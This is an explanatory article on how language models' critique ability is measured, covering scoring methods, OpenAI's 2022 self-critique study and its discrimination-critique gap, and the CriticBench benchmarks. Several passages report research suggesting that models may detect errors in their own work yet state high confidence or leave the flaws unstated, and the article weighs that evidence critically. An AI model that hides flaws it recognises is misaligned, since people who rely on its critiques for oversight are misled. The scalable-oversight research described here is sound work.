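# Measuring language models' critique ability across scale and domains

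## What a critique is and how one can be scored

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, such as an essay or a scientific paper. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to critique summaries, mathematical solutions, computer code and research proposals. The model or person that writes the critique is called the critic. How good a critic appears to be depends a good deal on the scoring method.

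Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". In their example, a shopper buys two packs of four razors. Each pack costs $4, but the second is free, and she has a $2 coupon. The question is how many cents each razor costs. Google's PaLM-2-L added the price of both packs, subtracted the coupon, divided the remaining $6 by eight razors and got 75. The researchers had the same model examine that answer. Its critique counted the second pack as free, which gave a total of $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and ended with the word "incorrect".

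The remark about the free pack is the critique. The word "incorrect" is a verdict, a judgment that the work is right or wrong without an explanation of the flaw. Discrimination is the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, whether or not one can name the flaw. Someone who rejected the answer because 75 cents sounds like a lot for a razor would have discriminated correctly without having a critique. This was a self-critique because PaLM-2-L was examining its own answer. A critique of another model's answer is a cross-critique.

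### Why researchers measure it

Much of the interest in critiques comes from the difficulty of supervising models. AI companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who misses the bug in a long program will give the program a good mark. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed that a model could point out flaws for the rater to confirm. The proposal depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. That is plausible for code, where checking that line 40 divides by zero takes less work than finding the error in the whole program.

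The same worry now extends to research done by AI. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) want to automate parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Tampered ML*, they point out that an AI agent may run an experiment competently but fail to notice that the experiment does not support the claim.

Researchers also hope that models can use critiques to correct their own output without human involvement. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) distinguish this self-correction, which aims to improve the answer, from oversight, which aims to make the human judge more accurate. It isn't obvious that self-correction should work, since, as Luo and colleagues note, a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced it. It might still work because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, recognizing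 an error can be easier than avoiding it (a completed sudoku takes a minute to check and much longer to solve). A model's generation-verification gap is how far its ability to check answers exceeds its ability to produce them, and this gap may not be positive.

### Three ways of scoring

A critique is free text, so there is no answer key to score it against. Researchers mostly score critiques in one of three ways. They check whether the critic finds a flaw they already know about, whether it agrees with experts, or whether the next draft is better after a reviser, the model that rewrites the work, has read the critique.

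Known flaws can be planted or natural. A planted flaw is an error inserted on purpose, so evaluators know exactly where it is and what is wrong. A natural flaw is one that the work's author, human or model, made unprompted. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of tests for fabricated statements, adds an intermediate class of "semi-natural" errors, where experimenters let the model make its own mistakes but set up conditions that make mistakes likely, for example by withholding text that the answer requires.

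Planted flaws are convenient, but they may not resemble real ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had twelve models review hardware designs written as code, with real and mechanically inserted bugs in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and only 9 of 504 planted ones. The difference is larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which studies a system that vets a model's answers to database questions. Some of the system's checks held back every planted error of their kind and the rest held back 70–90%, but the system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. It also held back between a third and two-fifths of the correct control answers, so it was only slightly more likely to hold back a wrong answer than a correct one.

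Planting errors can also make a test too hard. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to put bugs into code and asked them to verify that an AI critic missed each bug at least one time in three. These bugs were harder for people to spot than natural ones, and more severe on average.

A critic may get the known flaw "right" for a bad reason, and many tests collect only a verdict. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), for instance, had models examine about 3,800 answers to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, and scored only their verdicts of right or wrong. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people read critiques from that test. In 26% of these critiques the verdict was right but the critique was poor, and in another 14.6% the critique was good but the verdict was wrong.

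Mahmud found an extreme case in Llama 3.3 70B, which called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the bug in 41%. More capable models are better at identifying the specific flaw. Ebadian and colleagues gave models a sound experiment proposal and a tampered copy, in both orders. They then looked at the cases where a model picked the sound one in only one order, because lucky guesses should show up there. Even in those cases, the more capable models named the planted flaw more than 86% of the time.

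When nobody knows the flaws in advance, researchers usually rely on expert opinion. They either ask experts to rate the critique or compare it with what experts wrote. But experts disagree and overlook things. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS suggesting that as many as 23% of acceptance decisions could change with the choice of reviewers alone. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. A score that rewards overlap with the human reviewers would penalize those AI reviewers even if their criticisms were correct.

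How much this matters depends on how many of the "extra" complaints are valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) gives one estimate, for a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers. Of 100 complaints that matched nothing on the reference list, 40 described real limitations in finer detail than the list did, and 27 described plausible limitations that were missing from the list. The researchers sorted the complaints themselves and acknowledge that the results may be biased. Phan and colleagues try to avoid the problem by pooling the flaws raised by any reviewer, human or AI, and keeping those that the manuscript supports. However, a language model does that checking, and a flaw that every reviewer missed still earns no credit.

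Experts can also find a critique accurate but unhelpful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist agreed that an AI critique of a brain-imaging paper was factually accurate but judged it unconstructive because the paper's authors had no realistic way to fix the problem.

Scoring the revision that follows a critique measures the critique's usefulness directly. Tang and colleagues count a critique as good if the correction that follows it reaches the right answer. But a model can ignore the flawed solution, solve the problem afresh, and get full marks for a critique that did nothing. Tang and colleagues tuned their instructions and added a check to limit this. The quality of the revision also depends on the reviser. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced small critics with larger ones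 on writing tasks and kept the reviser fixed. The larger critics' critiques got better ratings, but the revisions barely improved on average. The revisions improved substantially when the researchers kept the critiques fixed and used a larger reviser.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose that a critic reads a pile of answers and flags the ones it takes to be flawed. Accuracy is the share of all the answers, flawed and sound, that it sorts correctly. Recall is the share of flawed answers that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that land on flawed answers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

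F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A critic with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

Suppose two critics review 100 answers, 40 of which are flawed. Critic A flags answers freely, while Critic B flags an answer only when it is sure.

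| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Flawed answers flagged | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Sound answers flagged by mistake | 24 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Precision | 36/60 = 60% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Recall | 36/40 = 90% | 20/40 = 50% |
| F1 | 72% | 67% |
| Accuracy | (36 + 36)/100 = 72% | (20 + 60)/100 = 80% |

Critic A has the higher F1 and critic B the higher accuracy, because F1 gives no credit for leaving sound answers alone. Critic B leaves all 60 of them alone, which makes up most of its accuracy but adds nothing to its F1. Leaving these answers out of the score has an advantage, since a critic that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 60% on this pile despite a recall of zero. But a critic that flagged everything would get a respectable-looking F1 of 57%.

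The ranking also depends on what share of the answers are flawed, so a benchmark's designers can change which critic wins by choosing how many flawed answers to include. Critic A still catches 90% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 40% of sound ones, while B still catches half and wrongly flags none. A then scores higher on F1 whenever more than a third of the answers are flawed, but higher on accuracy only when more than half are. In the example, 40% are flawed, so A wins on F1 and B wins on accuracy. With 10 flawed answers in 100, A's F1 drops to 33% while B's stays at 67%.

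F1 is defined differently across benchmarks. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where the task is to find the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, defines it as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Those two accuracies would be 90% and 60% for A, and 50% and 100% for B, which happen to give the same F1 scores as before, 72% and 67%. But this version of F1 does not depend on the share of flawed answers. If 10 answers in 100 were flawed, A would still score 72%, compared with 33% on the usual F1.

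Written critiques are most naturally scored one complaint at a time. Recall is then the share of real flaws that the critique reports, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. McAleese and colleagues found a tradeoff between the two, with longer critiques catching more bugs but also containing more invented bugs and nitpicks. They did not know what balance would be best for training. The harm from false alarms is easier to see in hardware review, since engineers who get too many will stop reading them. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs but also rejected 59% of the correct designs.

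### What a reviser does to the ranking

Suppose next that a reviser rewrites every flagged answer and repairs half of the correctly flagged ones. Critic A's flags lead to 18 repairs and B's to 10. But A also sends the reviser 24 answers that were fine. If the reviser spoils a quarter of those, A loses 6, for a net gain of 12 sound answers against B's 10. If it spoils half, A loses 12 and gains only 6, while B still gains 10. The two critics break even when the reviser spoils a third, so their ranking depends on the reviser even when their flags stay the same.

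Real models do spoil sound answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 openly downloadable models reconsider their own answers with no outside help, and counted repairs and spoilings separately. The net effect follows a simple identity:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × repair rate) − (share right at first × spoiling rate)

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 8B model had started with 17% of its answers right, but the 70B model had started with 89% right, so it made more answers wrong than it corrected.

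The repair rate isn't constant either. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing copies of one model on competition mathematics: a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer, and an open discussion among three peers who must all approve the answer. The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, at 0.861 compared with 0.644 for the peers. But a useful critique changed the next answer 33.6% of the time in the pipeline and 93.5% of the time in the discussion. The discussion also solved more problems, so a comparison based on precision alone would have favored the less successful method.

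### Size, lag and transfer

One question that comes up with every one of these measurements is whether the skill grows with model size. Luo and colleagues raised the possibility that small models lack the ability to critique and large ones have it, in which case we could learn little from tests on small models about what to expect from later models.

If models' ability to critique work lags behind their ability to produce it, they will produce work whose flaws neither they nor their supervisors can find. Saunders and colleagues also measured how far models' ability to say what is wrong with an answer lags behind their ability to tell that it is flawed.

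Lin and colleagues found that results varied with the type of task, so a critic's score on school mathematics may be a poor guide to how well it would critique a research proposal, which has no answer key.

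## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI scored the same critics in all three ways, using known flaws, people's judgments of the critiques, and the revisions that followed. Their models did topic-based summarization, in which a model reads a passage and summarizes one aspect of it. In one example, the passage was a story about a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring, and it ended with "Minecraft Steve". The question was about the story's setting, and the summary placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary did.

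OpenAI paid contractors, called labelers, by the hour to write the questions and training examples and to judge the results. They produced more than 6,000 questions with summaries, based on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

### One model for six tasks

The team trained each model to do six tasks.

| Task | What the model reads | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | Passage and question | A summary |
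| Critiqueability | Passage, question and summary | Yes or no: does the summary have a flaw? |
| Critique | Passage, question and summary | What is wrong with the summary |
| Helpfulness | The same, plus a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Critique-guided refinement | The same, plus a critique | A new summary that addresses the critique |
| Direct refinement | Passage, question and summary | A better summary |

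Training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned to predict text learns to imitate human examples. Using one model for every task matters for the later comparisons. If the discriminator and the critic were separate models, the discriminator might be the better model, and for that reason alone notice flaws that the critic couldn't explain.

For the two yes-or-no tasks, the team looked at the probabilities that the model gave to each word:

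score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

A high critiqueability score means the model rates a summary as flawed, and a high helpfulness score means it rates a critique as good. One of the team's randomly chosen samples summarizes why Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wanted a more limited view of human rights. The model gave this summary a critiqueability score of 0.51, then wrote five different critiques, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". It gave a helpfulness score of 0.70 to a critique with the right spelling and 0.13 to one that proposed adding an "l", and the labelers agreed on both. So a critique can count as helpful even if it is very minor.

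The team compared five models. The models were pretrained on different data, so parameter count was not a fair way to compare them. The team ranked them by their loss on the fine-tuning examples, which measures how badly a model predicts the human-written text. "Larger" below means lower loss.

Summaries have no answer key, so the team added four synthetic tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

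- **Addition.** The model adds two six-digit numbers. If it gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, a valid critique says that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4.
- **3-SAT.** The model chooses true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause holds. A valid critique names a clause that doesn't hold.
- **Alphabetizing.** The model sorts a list of words. A valid critique names a missing word, an extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order.
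- **RACE.** The model answers several multiple-choice questions about one passage. A valid critique names a wrongly answered question and gives the right answer.

### Helping people find flaws

To test whether critiques help people, the team asked labelers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw critiques by the team's best model, which wrote eight for each summary. The team removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, and a labeler could adopt a critique with one click. The summaries came from the best model and from labelers, who wrote some as well as they could and others to mislead the reader with a flaw that was hard to spot.

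Labelers working alone found something wrong with the model's own summaries 54% of the time and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. When shown critiques, they found something wrong 78% of the time and the average rating was 4.9. These results don't show that critiques made labelers more accurate, because a persuasive but mistaken critique of a good summary would also lower its rating.

The misleading summaries make a better test because the labeler who planted the flaw also wrote down what it was, and later checked whether other labelers had found it. They found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error. The labeler who planted the flaw also judged everything else that the other labelers reported. The share of reported flaws that were valid was about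 the same with help (71%) as without (73%), but labelers with help reported more flaws, so valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

Labelers did not work noticeably longer to achieve this. In an earlier trial, they took about 6.3 minutes both without critiques and with eight. They found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four, and 1.31 with eight.

In a forum post, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, Paul Christiano, who used to work with the team, called the test with planted flaws its cleanest evaluation. He thought it would be clearer still to test whether critiques help people judge a summary's quality faster and more accurately. The team had first tried something close to this. Labelers compared summaries, and the team treated the combined judgment of five unaided labelers as the truth. Critiques written by people made a labeler significantly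 more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The main experiment shows that people list more real flaws when a model helps them, but not whether they also get better at choosing between summaries, which is what a company needs from its raters.

Most of the additional flaws were also minor, and most concerned information the summary left out. But labelers found a greater number of major and critical flaws too.

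### Larger models as critics of their own work

A larger model is a better critic, but it also writes better summaries, so its own work has fewer and subtler flaws to find. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Less than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaws that labelers could find, compared with more than 30% of the best models' summaries.

The team separated the two effects by pairing every critic with every summarizer. For summaries by any given model, larger critics wrote helpful critiques more often. For any given critic, summaries by larger models were harder to critique, even when the team counted only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw. When each model critiqued its own summaries, the larger models still did better, so on this task scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing, as OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice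 flaws* (2022), also reported.

There are reasons not to extrapolate this trend very far. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' summaries, which may have given those models an advantage at self-critique, though the team thought the effect was minimal. The trend was also less consistent on the synthetic tasks. Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had no strong reason to consider it fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output instead of from examples to imitate. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train a code critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings of its critiques.

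Labelers rated critiques by the best of the 2022 models helpful considerably less often than critiques by people, but more often than those by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model not trained on this task.

### Revising with and without a critique

A second attempt may improve a summary even without a critique, so the team compared critique-guided refinement with direct refinement, in which the model just tries to improve the summary. In both cases, the model could keep the original summary if it gave that summary the better critiqueability score, and labelers compared the result with the original.

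The smaller models gained almost nothing from either kind of refinement. Without the option of keeping the original summary, they did exceptionally badly at following critiques. The larger models improved their summaries with both kinds of refinement. Critique-guided refinement seemed to beat direct refinement, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Christiano noted that the revised summaries won only about 60% of comparisons with the originals, which he considered suggestive but not decisive.

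Choosing among several critiques also takes extra computation, so a fair comparison should give the alternatives a similar amount. One alternative, writing eight new summaries and keeping the one with the lowest critiqueability score, did about as well as using critiques. Another, making eight direct refinements of the same summary and keeping the best by the same score, looked better than using critiques, although the results were noisy. Neither alternative uses a written account of the summary's flaws, so the improvement after a critique is weak evidence that the critique's content was useful.

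### Measuring the three gaps

Those rivals worked because the model could tell its better summaries from its worse ones. The team wanted to know how this ability compares with the ability to say what is wrong, and devised a way to put both on one scale. The idea is to let each ability choose between two answers and see how good the chosen answers are. For summaries, it works as follows:

1. The model writes two summaries in response to the same question. The average quality of such summaries, without any selection, is the generator's performance, G.
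2. The model gives each summary a critiqueability score. The quality of the summaries with the lower score is the discriminator's performance, D.
3. The model writes one critique of each summary. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are, and the summary with the less severe critique wins. An invalid critique counts as the least severe. The quality of the winners is the critic's performance, C.

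There are then three gaps:

- generator-discriminator gap = D − G
- generator-critique gap = C − G
- critique-discrimination gap = D − C

D − C equals (D − G) − (C − G). If D − G is positive, the model can tell which of its answers are better, and developers could use that to improve its output. If C − G is positive, a person can tell which answers are better with the help of the model's critiques. If D − C is positive, the model's yes-or-no judgments are a better guide than its critiques.

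Quality can mean a labeler's rating from 1 to 7 or the share of summaries without any flaw. It can also mean a win rate, which is how often labelers prefer the chosen summary to an ordinary summary by the same model, with ties counting as half a win. By definition, G has a win rate of 50%. If D is 62% and C is 58%, the generator-discriminator gap is 12 points, the generator-critique gap is 8, and the critique-discrimination gap is 4.

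Even a perfect judge cannot get a win rate above 75% when choosing between two summaries. Suppose the ordinary summary is the first of the two the model wrote. Half of the time, it is also the better one, so the judge picks it and it ties with itself, which counts as half a win. The other half of the time, the judge picks the second and wins. The win rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%. With N summaries to choose from, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N), or about 94% for eight.

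The maximum win rate is lower when answers can only be right or wrong, because two right answers tie, as do two wrong ones. The win rate is then (1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy before selection)/2. If a share p of the model's answers are right, a perfect judge choosing between two answers picks a right one unless both are wrong, which raises accuracy by p(1 − p). This increase is at most 25 percentage points, when p is one half, so the win rate cannot exceed 62.5%. A small gap on a synthetic task may therefore be a large fraction of the largest possible gap.

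This procedure avoids two problems with the simpler approach of measuring how accurately the model labels summaries as flawed or sound. First, accuracy depends on the share of flawed summaries, which differs between models. Second, a model could get good accuracy by recognizing difficult questions, which tend to have flawed answers, without noticing anything about the answer itself. Comparing two answers to the same question prevents this, because the question's difficulty affects both equally.

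The discriminator and the critic both beat unaided generation on every task, except those the models could not do at all. The critique-discrimination gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, but negative for addition, RACE and alphabetizing. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same across model sizes. It may have decreased with size on most synthetic tasks, but it increased on RACE.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that models are better at discriminating than at critiquing their own answers, and that the gap did not appear to shrink for larger models. This describes the results for summaries, but on three of the five tasks, the critic did better than the discriminator.

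The result on summaries also depends on labelers' judgments of which summary is better, and the assistance experiment had shown how many flaws labelers miss. If they tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, a discriminator trained on their judgments will agree with them more than it should. Two labelers comparing the same summaries agreed about 75% of the time, and no more often when they compared critiques. This raises a doubt about the broader plan, since OpenAI hoped that people would find critiques easier to judge than summaries.

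### Whether models "know" flaws they do not state

OpenAI took the positive gap as a sign that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". If that is right, a model could write an answer that it can recognize as flawed without revealing the flaw to the person relying on its critiques. But a gap between D and C can have other causes, some of which make the critic look better than it is, while others make it look worse.

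The critic's main advantage is that a program checks its guesses. For example, a model might add the same two numbers twice and get one right answer and one wrong one. The program accepts a critique only if it names a digit that really is wrong, so it never accepts a critique of the right answer. If the critic finds the wrong digit half of the time, the right answer wins in all of those cases and, by a coin toss, in half of the others, which makes 75% overall. The discriminator's rankings aren't checked, and it would have to rank the right answer above the wrong one 75% of the time to do as well.

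Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explains the negative gaps. They proposed a fairer comparison, in which the model's own helpfulness score replaces the outside check, and expected the discriminator to perform better in it on addition, alphabetizing and RACE. They did not run this comparison on those tasks.

OpenAI tested critiques on pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The model wrote several critiques of each summary, and the highest helpfulness score among them was used to estimate how flawed the summary was. The more critiques the model wrote, the more often this method picked out the honest summary. But the improvement leveled off, and without human help for the critic, the method never did as well as the discriminator's critiqueability score. One problem with this test is that helpfulness scores don't measure how severe a flaw is, so a correct complaint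 about spelling can get a high score on an honest summary.

The discriminator has other advantages. The models learned to summarize by imitating labelers, some of whom were more careful than others. A model may recognize a careless labeler's style in a summary and predict that the summary is flawed without having detected a specific flaw. It would then be right more often than chance, but there would be no unstated critique to extract. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance without being able to explain how.

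Some of the gap also came from giving the critic only one attempt per summary, since people's choices improved when the team showed them eight critiques of each. Those choices still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

A more direct way to look for unstated knowledge is to examine a model's internal activity. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether a model's worked solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time. Yet the model rated its confidence in its wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 it gave the right ones. Yuan and colleagues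 concluded that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

Their own follow-up gives some reason for doubt. They had the model write twelve solutions to each problem and used the probe to pick one, much as Saunders and colleagues used the discriminator to pick a summary. The probe's choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choices. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right 70% of the time and random choice 72%. Taking the most common answer was right 75% of the time on both models, and about 90% of problems had at least one correct solution among the twelve.

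A probe that had located the errors should have done much better than that. A good part of its 0.95 may come from recognizing hard problems, a cue that Saunders and colleagues removed by comparing two answers to the same question. Problem difficulty can't explain the whole score, since Yuan and colleagues found that wrong solutions generally scored higher than right solutions to the same problem. But that comparison used only 13 to 24 problems per model, and the difference was small for one of the four models.

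### What a constant gap means

Even if the gap on summaries is real, it is unclear how much its failure to shrink matters. Readers on an online forum disagreed about this soon after the study came out. Some found it concerning that larger models still detected more flaws than they explained. Others replied that critique and discrimination had improved with size at about the same rate, and that there was no particular reason to expect critique to improve faster. One argument was that the knowledge must be attainable, because a somewhat larger model can explain what a smaller one only detects. On this view, the gap would be interesting only if it persisted after trying all the usual techniques, such as drawing many critiques and keeping the best, or asking the model to reason step by step. Another reader compared the models to people who sense that something is wrong before they can say what,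 in which case the model would not be hiding an explanation because it would not have one yet.

The experiment with eight critiques partly tests the tricks, and the gap narrowed but apparently did not close. However, the experiment covered only one trick and five models, all from 2022 or earlier.

How much a constant gap matters depends on what the critic is for. If people want help finding flaws, it is enough that larger models write more useful critiques, which they did. The critic needs to be better if developers train a model to produce work in which people can't find flaws even with the critic's help. This training would reward the model for flaws that the critic can't explain, and with a constant gap, a discriminator could have detected some of them. Using a larger model as the critic helps, but only until the model in training is itself the largest available.

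Saunders and colleagues distinguished two goals for the critic in an appendix they labeled highly speculative. The easier goal is for the critic to at least keep up with the generator, since otherwise training would favor answers that look good to people but aren't. The more ambitious goal is for it to keep up with the discriminator, so that the model can explain to people why each of its poor answers is poor. Their results on summaries met only the easier goal.

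In December 2022, Jan Leike, a member of the team, called the gap "surprisingly small" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He reported that the team had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, both on toy tasks and on a set of code they had made for the purpose, and he asked why a large problem would be so hard to demonstrate. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size.

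Summarization may also be too easy a task to answer the question. A labeler can evaluate one of these summaries in around ten minutes, so a critic can point out little that a person could not have found alone. Saunders and colleagues expected the gap to be harder to close on difficult and realistic tasks. They also acknowledged that models may be unable to put some problems into words, and that better critique training would not reveal those problems.

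### Later relatives of the measurement

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full measurement on recent models, though researchers have borrowed parts of it. *ValueDCG* (2023) applied the critique-discrimination gap to human values by comparing whether a model "knows what" value a sentence expresses with whether it "knows why". *Critique-RL* (2025) trained critics in two stages, first to tell right answers from wrong ones and then to give feedback that leads to a correct revision. In its worked example, the critic could spot the error after the first stage, but it added a suggestion that led to the right answer only after the second. This at least shows that developers can train the two abilities separately.

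Two other studies compare critique with generation. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across answering a question, judging an answer to it and correcting that answer, although models could still correctly judge some answers they couldn't produce or correct. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compared eight models and used a much stronger one, GPT-5.4, as the judge. The eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 88–96% of the verdicts in their critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts. These figures suggest a large generator-critique gap for weak models, at least for verdicts.

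In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the recent measure most similar to the critique-discrimination gap. They gave seven models pairs of answers, with a flaw planted in one answer of each pair, and asked which answer was better and why. On a set of 245 difficult pairs, the share of correct choices whose explanation identified the flaw ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%), and the model that graded the explanations was sometimes too strict. GPT-4o, one of the seven, wrote the answers, so the other six were critiquing another model's work, whereas Saunders and colleagues measured self-critique.

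The size of a gap can mislead, as the same figures show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer in 89.7% of cases and also explained the choice properly in 76.9%, a gap of about 13 points. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored about 27% and 20%, a gap of only 7 points. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 properly explained 86% of its correct choices, compared with 75% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's gap is smaller because it made so few correct choices to explain.

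## Right-or-wrong verdicts on maths, code and facts: two benchmarks named CriticBench

OpenAI's labelers had to judge critiques of summaries by hand. When questions have an answer key, a program can instead check whether a critic's verdict matches the key. Two groups built benchmarks this way, and both named theirs CriticBench. Luo and colleagues, mostly at Google, published the first in 2023, and Lin and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, published the second in 2024. In most of the tests, the critic wrote an analysis before its verdict, but only the verdict counted.

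Both studies tested models that are now far out of date. The studies' claims about model size are still worth examining closely, as is a scoring problem that recurs in newer tests.

### How Google got from 780,000 answers to 3,234

Luo and colleagues took questions from three existing sets: GSM8K for school math, HumanEval for Python programming, and TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Google's PaLM-2 models, in five sizes, answered each question 64 times, or 100 times for code, producing about 780,000 answers. A program labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing numbers, running tests on the code, or matching the multiple-choice option.

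The researchers then narrowed these down in three ways:

- **Convincing wrong answers.** They kept one right and one wrong answer per question and model, about 15,000 in all. The wrong one had to be the model's most common mistake. If 50 of 100 answers are right, 40 agree on one wrong value and 10 on another, the pick comes from the 40. For code, they chose among the failing programs that passed the most tests.
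- **Better authors.** They dropped the answers by the two smallest models, which were very poor.
- **Uncertain questions.** They divided the number of right answers by the number of answers that gave the most common wrong value, and kept questions where this ratio was close to 1. For GSM8K, the range was about 0.35 to 1.4. For code, they kept the tasks that a model failed at least as often as it solved.

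The result was 3,234 answers, about a thousand from each set. Exactly half of them were right, so a critic that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

The purpose of the last filter was to remove questions too easy or too hard to separate strong models from weak ones. But it also makes self-critique harder in a particular way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, looked at how critics work and found that they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Suppose a model does only this with its own work. It reaches the right answer with probability r and its favorite wrong answer with probability w, so it accepts the right answer r of the time and rejects the wrong one 1 − w of the time. Half of the items are right, so:

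accuracy = ½ × r + ½ × (1 − w) = ½ + (r − w)/2

The filter selects questions where r and w are about equal. On those questions, accuracy is about 50% no matter how capable the model is. To judge its own answers more accurately than that, a model has to gain some information from reading them.

### Scores near chance

Every medium-sized or smaller model, including smaller PaLM-2 models and models from Meta's LLaMA families, scored close to 50% on all three sets. The largest model, PaLM-2-L, did clearly better on math and TruthfulQA but reached only 54.14% on code. The standard error on a set of that size is roughly 1.5 points, so this is probably slightly better than chance. Luo and colleagues note that even expert programmers often struggle to judge code without running it.

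A few of the near-chance scores may partly reflect formatting. If a model gave no verdict in the expected form, the researchers recorded "correct", so a model that never gave one would also score 50%. They describe such cases as rare.

Self-critique improved with model size on GSM8K, but it was poor throughout on code and stayed near chance at every size on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggested that wrong answers on TruthfulQA mostly come from misconceptions that persist when the model checks its answer, while wrong answers in math mostly come from slips in reasoning or arithmetic, which checking can catch.

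They did not test this directly, but one of their results fits it. PaLM-2-L beat chance on TruthfulQA when judging answers from a mix of small, medium and large models, but not when judging its own. One would expect this if the smaller models had some misconceptions that PaLM-2-L lacked.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide better evidence, from 37 models and nine tasks. They measured what a checker contributes as follows:

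verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Gains were larger for math and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge. Checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it, so there is less to gain.

However, Lu and colleagues also found that models gained little from checking their own answers on any of the tasks, and that better solvers gained no more than weaker ones. One likely reason is that newer models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3, a family of models trained to reason at length, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3. So the improvement with size that Google saw on GSM8K may not continue in current models, at least in how much self-checking improves their answers.

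Judging its own answers did help PaLM-2 somewhat. A standard way to raise math accuracy is to draw many answers and take the most common one, which brought PaLM-2 from 80.7% to 91.3% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose to 92.7% when the model, on questions where it was uncertain, first discarded the answers it judged wrong. The same step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 95.8% to 96.2%.

### Does critique "emerge" at a certain size?

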